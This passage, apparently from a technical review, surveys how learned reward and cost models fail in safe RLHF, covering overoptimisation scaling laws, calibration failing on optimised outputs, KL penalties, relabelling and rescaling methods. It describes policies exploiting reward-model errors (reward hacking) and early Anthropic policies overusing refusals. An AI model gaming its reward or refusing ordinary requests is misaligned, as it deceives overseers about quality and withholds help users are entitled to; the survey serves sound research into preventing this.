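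The one experiment with human labels used a small language model and the Safe RLHF data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons and Safe RLHF won 76.5%. But the experiment provides little evidence about overshooting, because even a policy trained on reward alone had an average learned cost of −0.57, which already meets a limit of 0.

### When the learned cost is too high

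Overestimating the cost reduces the reward the agent earns. If the delivery robot's model had learned a cost of 4v instead of the true 3v, training would settle at a speed of 3. The true cost would then be 9 and the reward 51, although a reward of 64 is available within the limit.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method, RLSF, whose errors go in this direction. An evaluator watches a whole run, then labels each segment as safe or unsafe. A single unsafe moment makes the whole segment unsafe. RLSF has to work out from these labels which individual states are dangerous, and gives each state a cost of 0 or 1.

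In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its states are safe. For long segments this product is close to zero even when every state is probably safe: 500 states that are each safe with 99% probability give a product of 0.7%. This makes training unstable, so RLSF gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the states. This labels every unsafe state correctly, but it also labels a safe state as unsafe whenever another state in its segment is unsafe.

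With enough data, the classifier's best estimate of the probability that state s is safe is

p(s) = d_safe(s) / (d_safe(s) + d_unsafe(s)),

where d_safe and d_unsafe measure how often the state occurs in segments with each label. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if p(s) is below one half. Suppose a car passes the same harmless stretch of road in 100 segments, and in 60 of them it later cuts off another driver. The classifier then gives the stretch of road a 40% chance of being safe, so it costs 1. The 40% is perfectly calibrated as the probability that a segment containing this road gets a safe label. As the probability that the road itself is safe, it is badly wrong.

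Safe steps are more likely to be mislabelled as unsafe in longer segments. If 1% of steps are unsafe, independently of one another, a safe step gets the wrong label 9% of the time in a segment of 10 steps, 50% in a segment of 70, and over 99.99% in a segment of 1,000. In practice, unsafe steps tend to cluster, which leaves more segments free of them and reduces the error.

Chirra and colleagues prove that if the feedback covers every state and the classifier fits it perfectly, the expected learned cost is never lower than the true one. Any policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost therefore also stays within the true limit. The difference between the two costs equals the discounted time that the policy spends in safe states wrongly labelled unsafe. This overestimate is certain to vanish only if every segment is one step long, which would take 1,000 labels for a run of 1,000 steps.

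Li and colleagues included RLSF in their comparison, and their results show how much reward an overestimate can cost.

| Task | Limit | Learned cost | True cost | Reward | Reward when trained on true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 89.52 | 8.20 | 5.78 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 80.48 | 20.05 | 1.07 | 4.77 |
| Button | 40 | 78.04 | 4.26 | −2.01 | 8.96 |

The learned cost ended far above the limit on all three tasks. While it stays above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising and reward counts for less and less. On Button, where the robot earns reward for getting closer to its target, its total reward was negative. On the running tasks, RLSF lost about a fifth of the reward.

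These figures probably overstate the weakness of RLSF. Li and colleagues attribute the result to feedback on long segments, and Chirra and colleagues recommend shorter ones for tasks with long runs and rare violations. In tests on Safety Gymnasium and simulated driving, Chirra and colleagues report performance close to that of training with a known cost function. But shorter segments take more of the evaluator's time, so the number of labels engineers can collect partly determines how cautious the policy will be.

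### Errors in the predicted future cost

Training can also underestimate costs even when the cost function is correct. Most methods train an extra network, the cost critic, to predict the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state, and use its predictions to update the policy. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that these predictions tend to be too low.

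Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Some methods train the critic's prediction for one step on the lowest prediction for the next step, which passes the underestimate back to earlier steps. A similar bias arises in methods that change the policy gradually, because the policy moves towards actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate.

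Gao and colleagues tested two established algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, which both use the costs the simulator supplies. They compared the critic's predictions with the average total cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low during training, across different tasks.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost gets more weight when the critic's predictions are below the costs of recent runs, and less when they are above. Gao and colleagues argue that some overestimation is useful near known dangers, where it discourages exploration, and report that MICE greatly reduces violations while earning about as much reward as other methods. If the cost function were learned, though, the memory would contain that function's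 mistakes. It stores only states with a positive cost, so it would never record a dangerous state to which the learned function assigns zero.

Engineers can detect a critic's error without knowing the true cost. Suppose the delivery robot drives at a speed of 6, with a learned cost of 12 and a true cost of 18, and the critic predicts 9. Engineers can find the critic's error of 3 by comparing its predictions with the learned costs of finished trips. To find the gap of 6 between the learned and true costs, they need new information about how harmful the trips are.

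An error in the critic is also less likely to last than an error in the learned cost function. In the training procedure of Li and colleagues, the multiplier λ responds to the average learned cost of the policy's runs, not to the critic's predictions. If the critic's error leads the policy to incur too much cost, λ rises until the average returns to the limit. The violations then happen mostly during training, which matters if a robot learns in the real world but not if it learns in a simulator. Consistent with this correction, all six of their policies trained on the true costs ended within 5% of the limit. The multiplier can't correct an error in the cost function in this way, because the error distorts the average that λ responds to.

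### Training without a cost model

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, propose skipping the reward and cost models. They argue that errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate over the hundreds of decisions a robot makes in a run, and that constrained reinforcement learning then adds more errors. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on recorded segments of behaviour. People have compared pairs of segments for how well they do the task and labelled each segment as safe or unsafe.

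PreSa gives each segment a score that measures how much more likely the policy is to take the segment's actions than a reference policy:

score = Σ_t γ^t · β · log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)),

where γ reduces the weight of later steps and β sets the scale. If z is the average score, σ(score − z) serves as the policy's implied probability that the segment is safe. Training fits the task comparisons as well as possible, on the condition that the average probability of the correct safety label is at least some threshold q. A policy meets this condition by making safe segments more likely and unsafe segments less likely. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it, as in ordinary constrained training.

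Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on a benchmark of 38 simulated control tasks. For each dataset, a program generated 10,000 labelled pairs of segments. They compared PreSa with a version of Safe RLHF that learns reward and cost models from feedback and then trains a policy with CDT, an existing method for learning safe policies from recorded data. They also ran CDT with the true rewards and costs. The table shows averages for the 17 tasks reported in detail, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1.

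| Group of tasks | PreSa: reward, cost | Safe RLHF with CDT: reward, cost | CDT with true values: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (10) | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.24, 1.50 | 0.52, 1.24 |
| BulletGym (4) | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.53, 1.71 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| MetaDrive driving (3) | 0.27, 0.44 | 0.39, 1.28 | 0.34, 0.60 |

In every group, PreSa's average cost was below the limit and Safe RLHF's was above it, but PreSa also earned less reward. Of the 17 individual tasks, PreSa exceeded the limit on 3, with a cost of up to 1.96, and Safe RLHF exceeded it on 12.

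These results don't show that the learned cost model caused the violations. Even with the true costs, CDT exceeded the limit on 10 of the 17 tasks, so much of the problem seems to come from how it trains the policy. A fairer test of the argument would compare learned and true costs under a method that reliably stays within the limit when given the true costs.

Skipping the cost model also removes the safety limit. The threshold q sets how well the policy must sort recorded segments, and it doesn't translate into a maximum cost. On DroneCircle, a task in which a simulated drone flies in circles, raising q from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, and only the highest setting met the cost limit. Engineers could find that setting because the simulator reported the true cost. The threshold also applies to an average, so easily classified segments can make up for hard ones. Because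 the score adds up all the actions in a segment, training also makes the harmless actions in an unsafe segment less likely. This resembles the labelling problem in RLSF and may explain some of the lost reward.

PreSa can also be sensitive to its other settings. Gong and colleagues describe it as robust to β and to α, the corresponding scale for the task comparisons. But on BallRun, where a ball has to move fast without breaking safety rules, the cost was 0.10 with α = 0.4, 2.80 with α = 0.6 and 0.12 with α = 0.8.

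Gong and colleagues prove that a policy's average safety score on a large dataset is close to its expected score on new segments, if those segments come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will probably remain safe in use. This doesn't follow, because a trained policy produces its own segments, which may look quite different from the recorded ones.

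The test of PreSa with human feedback used two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People compared and labelled runs, and evaluators later judged runs of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. The evaluators rated 85% of PreSa's behaviour as safe on average, against 63% for Safe RLHF with CDT. A third policy, trained only on people's overall preferences without separate safety labels, reached 77%. The evaluation used 10 runs per method across three seeds, so PreSa's 8-point advantage over the third policy could easily be chance.

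## Why calibration fails on outputs chosen by optimisation

Suppose a cost model gives each of 1,000 responses a 2% chance of being harmful, and 20 of them are harmful. On these responses the model is perfectly calibrated. But if 10 of the harmful ones are among the 50 with the highest reward, a policy that learns to produce only those 50 will produce a harmful response 20% of the time. The cost model still predicts a 2% risk, and a calibration test on all 1,000 responses would not have revealed the error.

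### The argument

The example illustrates a general argument with three premises:

1. A calibration test shows that a model's errors average out over a particular set of outputs.
2. Training changes which outputs the policy produces.
3. Training favours outputs whose rewards are too high or whose costs are too low.

If all three hold, the model is less reliable on the trained policy's outputs than on the test outputs, and it errs by rating them as better or safer than they are.

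The premise about averages follows from the definition of calibration, and changing the outputs is the purpose of training. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether training favours the model's mistakes, which it doesn't always do. If the 20 harmful responses had been spread evenly over the range of rewards, only one of the top 50 would have been harmful, and the 2% estimate would still have been right. Selecting by reward makes the estimate too low when, among responses with the same predicted risk, those with higher rewards are harmful more often. That seems likely for chatbots, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question is more useful to the person who asked than a vague one, and a cost model that fails to detect the danger gives both the same low cost.

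Engineers can check for this before training by testing calibration separately on the responses with the highest rewards. In the example, they would expect one harmful response among the top 50 and find 10. But the test can miss the problem, because a trained policy can concentrate on responses that were too rare before training to appear in any sample of practical size.

A reward model has some protection, because the policy selects on the reward itself. Suppose that among all possible responses to a prompt, those that score 3 are worth 3 on average, and the same holds for every other score. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each response y a probability proportional to

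π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

so any two responses with the same score become more common by the same factor. Training then changes how often the policy produces responses that score 3, but not the mix of responses within that group, which is still worth 3 on average. Picking the best of n responses has the same property. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a stronger condition in a proof. They set each response's learned reward equal to its expected true reward given all the data, and the learned and true averages then agree for every policy.

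An ordinary calibration test can't establish either condition. A test set of 10,000 responses will probably contain none with a score that only one response in a million reaches, so the test provides little evidence about such scores. Tests also usually pool many prompts, whereas the policy chooses among responses to one prompt at a time, so errors that cancel across prompts in the test may not cancel when the policy makes its choice.

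*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a score that is informative at first and misleading later. A system produces three possible outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their chances of being acceptable are 90%, 60% and 40%. The reward is 0.6 times this chance plus 0.4 times a spurious score for something irrelevant. If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the rare third output has the highest reward although it is the least likely to be acceptable. The table shows what happens as engineers lower β, which makes the system optimise harder.

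| β | Share of the third output | Average reward | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 47% |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, but strong optimisation moves it to the third. The average reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

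### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

Anthropic encountered this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the first large studies of reward models for chatbots. The study's main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmfulness. The researchers trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and held out 35% of the data to test calibration.

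The models did well on this test, and the researchers concluded that they could trust the scores as long as the crowdworkers were representative of the people using the system and the policy's scores stayed within the range that the calibration test covered.

Training pushed the policies towards higher scores, where this conclusion became less reliable. In the split-data experiment described earlier, the two reward models began to disagree after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

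The researchers also saved copies of a policy at several points in training, had crowdworkers compare them, and converted the results into Elo points. The reward model predicted much larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

Selecting overrated responses explains only part of that gap. The predictions were based on single replies to conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers talked to the policies being tested. When the researchers scored those conversations instead, a large part of the gap disappeared. They also point out that preferences may not combine as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. If people prefer B to A 88% of the time and C to B 88% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer C to A 98% of the time, but the true figure could be lower even if both 88% figures are exact.

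The reward models were also less accurate on better responses. One of them ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the responses came from the first models, and 67% when they came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. This drop alone doesn't show a loss of calibration, because two good responses usually have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be less accurate on close pairs. But the researchers had few examples of very good responses, and they blame this shortage for the loss of calibration at high scores.

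Overoptimisation for safety made some early policies unhelpful rather than dangerous. They told users to seek professional help whenever the users showed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response in each pair, so the data included examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests. A simple refusal scored near the top of the range, so the policies learned to overuse it.

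### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training a policy past the point where its true quality peaks, while its learned reward keeps rising. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

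The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the results followed

gold score = d(a − b·d) for picking the best of n responses,

gold score = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = e^(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

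Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. One is noise in the proxy. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then a response that scores x above average is on average better by only

x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If true quality and noise have equal variances, a response that scores 4 above average is expected to be only 2 better. This noise exaggerates the gains but never makes further optimisation harmful. The researchers mainly attribute the decline to the other cause, which is that the proxy relies on features that stop predicting quality outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

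The experiment also shows that ordinary recalibration does little to prevent this. The gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred, however close the scores were, so the proxies' probabilities were miscalibrated. The researchers corrected this by rescaling each proxy's scores. But multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which of n responses scores highest, so the corrected proxies led to exactly the same overoptimisation.

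Like the proxies, the gold model is a language model, and it may share their mistakes. The set-up also leaves out human raters' errors, so it measures only part of the problem.

### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes these policies, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

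The training score can also rise while quality falls when a checklist replaces the reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy to satisfy written criteria for medical answers and used a separate medical test as the gold standard. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

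Aouad and colleagues examined how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In a simplified model with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the true gain is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling, though it can still do damage. Extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40%.

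Tests of the prediction used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, but a curve proportional to log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so the prediction still needs testing on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

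Some training runs leave calibration largely intact. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, turned a language model into a judge that estimates how likely an answer to a maths problem is to be correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, froze it, and used its probabilities as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. On the 25,600 answers the policy produced during training, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. A judge built on the same language model that used the standard method, taking its estimates from next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as with a reward based on the correct answers.

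This is evidence against the idea that optimisation always destroys calibration quickly. But the authors' company makes the judge, and the run lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too few for overoptimisation to appear. The test also used maths answers, which are either right or wrong, so it is weak evidence about outputs on which people disagree.

The judge did worse in a second experiment, on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Even a calibrated judge would make part of this error, because choosing problems that the policy fails selects answers that are worse than they look, much as selecting by reward picked out the harmful responses in the first example.

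### When a low average error is enough

The experiments show that overoptimisation happens, but they don't show when engineers can rule it out. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions under which an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure the reward model's error as its expected distance from the true reward on the training data, and the policy's quality by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

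They show that if the data give every possible output some probability, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. In the simple case of a single prompt with true rewards between 0 and 1, the policy picks the response with the highest learned reward. If that response is worse than the best one by L, the model's errors on the two responses must add up to at least L. If the rarest response makes up a share q of the data, these errors add at least q · L to the expected error, so an expected error below q · L rules out a loss of L or more.

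The expected error has to be very small because q is very small. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, the expected error has to be below one in ten million. Most of a language model's possible responses are far less likely than one in a million. Fluri and colleagues show that the required error also depends on the probability of the least likely output in the general case, and conclude that achieving such a low error is usually infeasible.

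They then fix ε and ask which data are unsafe. Suppose a bad policy uses only outputs that make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could be exactly right about everything else and wrongly give those outputs the highest reward. Its expected error would be within the limit, but optimising it would produce the bad policy. Their example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data look like that, so a mistake about such answers barely affects the average error.

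Adding answers in one harmful style to the data solves the problem only for that style. If there are more than 1/ε harmful styles that don't overlap, then in any dataset at least one of them must make up less than ε of the data. With ε = 0.01, 101 styles are enough to make every dataset unsafe.

These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward model with a low average error exists, but not that training is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The measurements of overoptimisation add some evidence about what training produces, since they involve reward models from ordinary training. But the regret in those experiments was moderate, far below that of the worst possible policy.

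### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

The KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors but is meant to limit how far training changes the outputs. If the policy stays close to its starting point, a calibration test on outputs from before training should remain roughly valid.

However, a small distance can allow a large increase in harm. In the example with 1,000 responses, restricting the policy to the top 50 produces a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3. A policy can reach the same 20% rate of harm with a divergence of only 0.3 by making the harmful responses more common and otherwise keeping the original proportions. To guarantee that harm at most doubles, from 2% to 4%, engineers would have to keep the divergence below 0.008. In Anthropic's runs, the divergence was typically below 100 and the penalty's weight was 0.001, so the penalty rarely reduced the reward by more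 than 0.1 points. The researchers thought they might not have needed the penalty.

A heavier penalty still offers little protection against errors on rare outputs. Suppose a harmful response has a starting probability of one in a million, all other responses have the same learned reward, and β is 0.1. The penalised policy produces the harmful response half the time if the reward model overrates it by 0.1 · ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4. If the response is a million times rarer, an error of 2.8 is enough. The error needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, while the response's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if, for every prompt, the starting policy gives some bad response a low enough probability, comparisons of the policy's outputs can't guarantee low regret, even with a KL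 penalty.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Policies that had moved the same distance had the same gold score whatever the weight of the penalty, but a heavier penalty gave them a higher proxy score and so widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early can be very effective if engineers know when to stop, but real projects have no gold model to show them when the gold score peaks.

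### Fresh labels on current outputs

Engineers can instead let the outputs change and test calibration on the new ones. They collect judgements of what the policy now produces, retrain the reward or cost model on them, and continue. PbCRL's second stage of labelling is one example. For the 50 high-reward responses, this would reveal the error at once, because raters would find 10 harmful responses where the cost model predicted one.

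Anthropic's researchers retrained their models on new comparisons about once a week for five weeks. To check that the benefit didn't come from more data, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. The first policy's data came only from the earliest models. The second's came in equal parts from those models, from responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This shows that fresh labels improve the policy, but not that the final reward model was calibrated on the final policy's outputs.

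Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of relabelling. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, four rounds would raise it from 3.1 to 7.3. This assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Relabelling leaves a unchanged, so it doesn't remove the exaggeration that comes from noise.

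Each new model is also out of date as soon as training resumes, because the policy stops exploiting the errors that raters have just corrected and can move on to others. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which such problems persisted through repeated rounds. Rare harms are also hard to find. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, raters need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. More labels don't fix mistakes that raters keep making, such as approving a polished answer with subtle errors.

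Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of the benefit without new labels. They point out that a reward model can be wrong about the current policy even if it learned from unlimited data. When a network can't represent people's preferences exactly, it settles on the best compromise for the outputs in its training data, and the best compromise for the current outputs is generally different. They therefore retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each pair of responses y and z the weight

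(π(y) · π(z)) / (π_ref(y) · π_ref(z)).

If the policy now produces each of the two responses ten times as often as it did at the start, the pair counts 100 times as much. Ackermann and colleagues report that this weighting leads to better summaries and chatbot answers than standard training.

The weights make the estimate less stable as the policy moves away from the one that generated the compared responses. One term in the error bound is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons, so if W grows tenfold, keeping that term the same requires 100 times as many comparisons. Reweighting also can't add information about a response that nobody compared, however often the policy now gives it.

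### Pessimistic scores

Pessimistic methods are meant to stop training from favouring overrated outputs. They lower the reward, or raise the cost, of any output whose estimate is uncertain. Suppose response A scores 5 ± 3 and response B scores 4 ± 0.5. Ordinary training favours A, but training on the lower ends of the ranges favours B, at 3.5 against 2. A response with a lucky overestimate then wins only if its cautious estimate is also high.

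Using pessimistic reward estimates has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues, in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail while one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds, as long as the data cover the relevant outputs well enough. Treating the reward model as uncertain has also helped in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models, each used to pick the best of up to 405 responses. Responses picked by the plain Bradley–Terry model had the lowest gold scores, and those picked by a Bayesian version had the highest. But the Bayesian version changes more than how the model handles uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

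Pessimism works only if the model's uncertainty is higher for the outputs it gets wrong. In the example with 1,000 responses, suppose the cost model gives every response an estimated risk of 2% and an upper bound of 5%. Its uncertainty is then the same for the harmful responses as for the rest, so replacing 2% with 5% raises every cost equally, and the policy still picks the same 50. An ensemble, which treats disagreement among several reward models as a sign of uncertainty, fails in the same way when all its members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it.

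Pessimism also has a drawback when the model's uncertainty is justified. Unfamiliar outputs include new kinds of good and harmful answers, and a large deduction for uncertainty rules out both. The policy then stays close to familiar outputs, much as it would under a strong KL penalty.

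## Training and correcting reward models so that their confidence is right

A reward model's confidence can be wrong for several reasons, and each needs a different repair. The gaps between its scores may be too wide or too narrow, which rescaling can correct. The training labels may record which output people preferred but not how strongly. The data may contain too few of some kinds of comparison. The model may have learned to score confident wording highly whether or not the content is right.

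### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T).

A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Engineers leave the reward model itself unchanged and pick the T that minimises the usual loss on labelled comparisons kept out of training. Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one:

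confidence = σ(a · m + b),

where m is the margin by which the model's favourite outscores the other output, and the confidence is the estimated probability that raters agree with the model.

The earlier set of 100 pairs shows how the two differ. The model was calibrated on the 40 pairs with a score difference of 0.4 and overconfident on the 60 with a difference of 2.2.

| | Difference 0.4 | Difference 2.2 | ECE |
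|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 60% | 75% | |
| Original model | 60% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Temperature scaling (T = 1.95) | 55% | 76% | 0.02 |
| Platt scaling (a = 0.39, b = 0.25) | 60% | 75% | 0 |

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to all pairs, so here it fixes a large error but introduces a smaller one. Platt scaling fits both groups exactly, but it also assigns 56% confidence to an exact tie, which can't be right because equal scores favour neither response.

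Neither method changes which output scores higher, so the model's accuracy and its choice of the best of n responses stay the same. In training with a KL penalty, dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. Some algorithms remove even this effect. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes as the mainstream choice, samples several responses to a prompt. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 then give the same result as scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, so the temperature has no effect. Engineers who can already tune β therefore gain nothing in training from temperature scaling. The scaling helps when something uses the probability directly, such as a rule that sends uncertain comparisons to a person.

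Rescaling needs little data because it estimates only one or two numbers. In the example, 100 pairs give an estimate of 1/T with a standard error of about 0.13, which puts T roughly between 1.5 and 2.6. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.04.

However, the pairs used to fit the temperature have to resemble those on which engineers will use the model. Suppose training moves the policy to outputs where, when two scores differ by 2.2, raters prefer the higher-scoring output only 60% of the time. The right temperature would then be 5.4, but the old one, 1.95, would still predict 76%. More comparisons of the old outputs would only make the estimate of 1.95 more precise. If raters usually preferred the lower-scoring output, no temperature would work, and rescaling could at best push every prediction towards 50%.

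### Learning from the strength of a preference

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence of how strong the preference is to each comparison, such as how quickly the rater decided or how many raters agreed. Quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences, but two seconds may be quick for one rater and slow for another. The method therefore ranks comparisons by strength only within groups where the evidence means roughly the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one rater.

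For each comparison, the reward model computes s, the winner's score minus the loser's. Training then fits these values to the sorted list with the Plackett–Luce formula, after adding an artificial item with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom. For a list with one strong preference (s₁) and one weak preference (s₂), the loss is

−log(e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)) − log(e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)).

The second term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the weak preference, because e^s / (e^s + 1) equals σ(s). The first term is small only if s₁ is well above both s₂ and 0. The loss therefore trains the model to score the winner above the loser in both comparisons, and by more in the strong one. For a list with a single comparison, only the Bradley–Terry loss remains, so engineers can also include comparisons that have no strength signal.

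In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Its performance fell when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times. Much of the gain therefore came from the information in those times.

They also tested three signals on real comparisons from MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. Sorting by agreement among the four raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, averaged over 30 runs. Sorting by whether raters called their preference "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.41). Response time performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because raters also had to give reasons and rate several qualities separately, which lengthened the recorded times.

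The 3-point gain is over a model trained on binary labels. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the vote shares would use the same information about agreement and would be trained directly to produce calibrated probabilities. Comparing ResponseRank with that model would show whether the ranking step adds anything.

ResponseRank's results also say little about calibration. Kaufmann and colleagues measure success by accuracy and by the Pearson Distance Correlation,

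PDC = Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |r(X) − r(X′)|),

where X and X′ are two random outputs, u is the true score and r the learned one. A high value means that the learned gaps are large where the true gaps are large. Doubling every learned score leaves the PDC unchanged, although it turns a calibrated model into an overconfident one. They chose this property deliberately, to measure relative strength separately from scale and from correct order. Since the ranking loss also makes the scores fit more than people's choices, engineers who want probabilities from ResponseRank should rescale its scores and test them.

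### Ratings drawn from conversations

Another way to get more from each label is to rate responses one at a time. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took such ratings from real conversations with chatbots, using a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They then searched for further signs of approval and dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 responses rated from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

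The reward model estimates three probabilities for each response: that its rating y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training adds up the ordinary classification losses for these three questions, a method called ordinal regression. The score is the expected rating:

r = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

With probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6. Each step adds one point, so the score is based on equal spacing between the four ratings, although the loss doesn't require it.

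Since each response has its own rating, scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure. On 948 held-out responses, WildReward was better than several models trained on comparisons at separating responses that users liked from those they disliked. But the test ratings came from the same automatic procedure as the training ratings, which probably gave WildReward an advantage.

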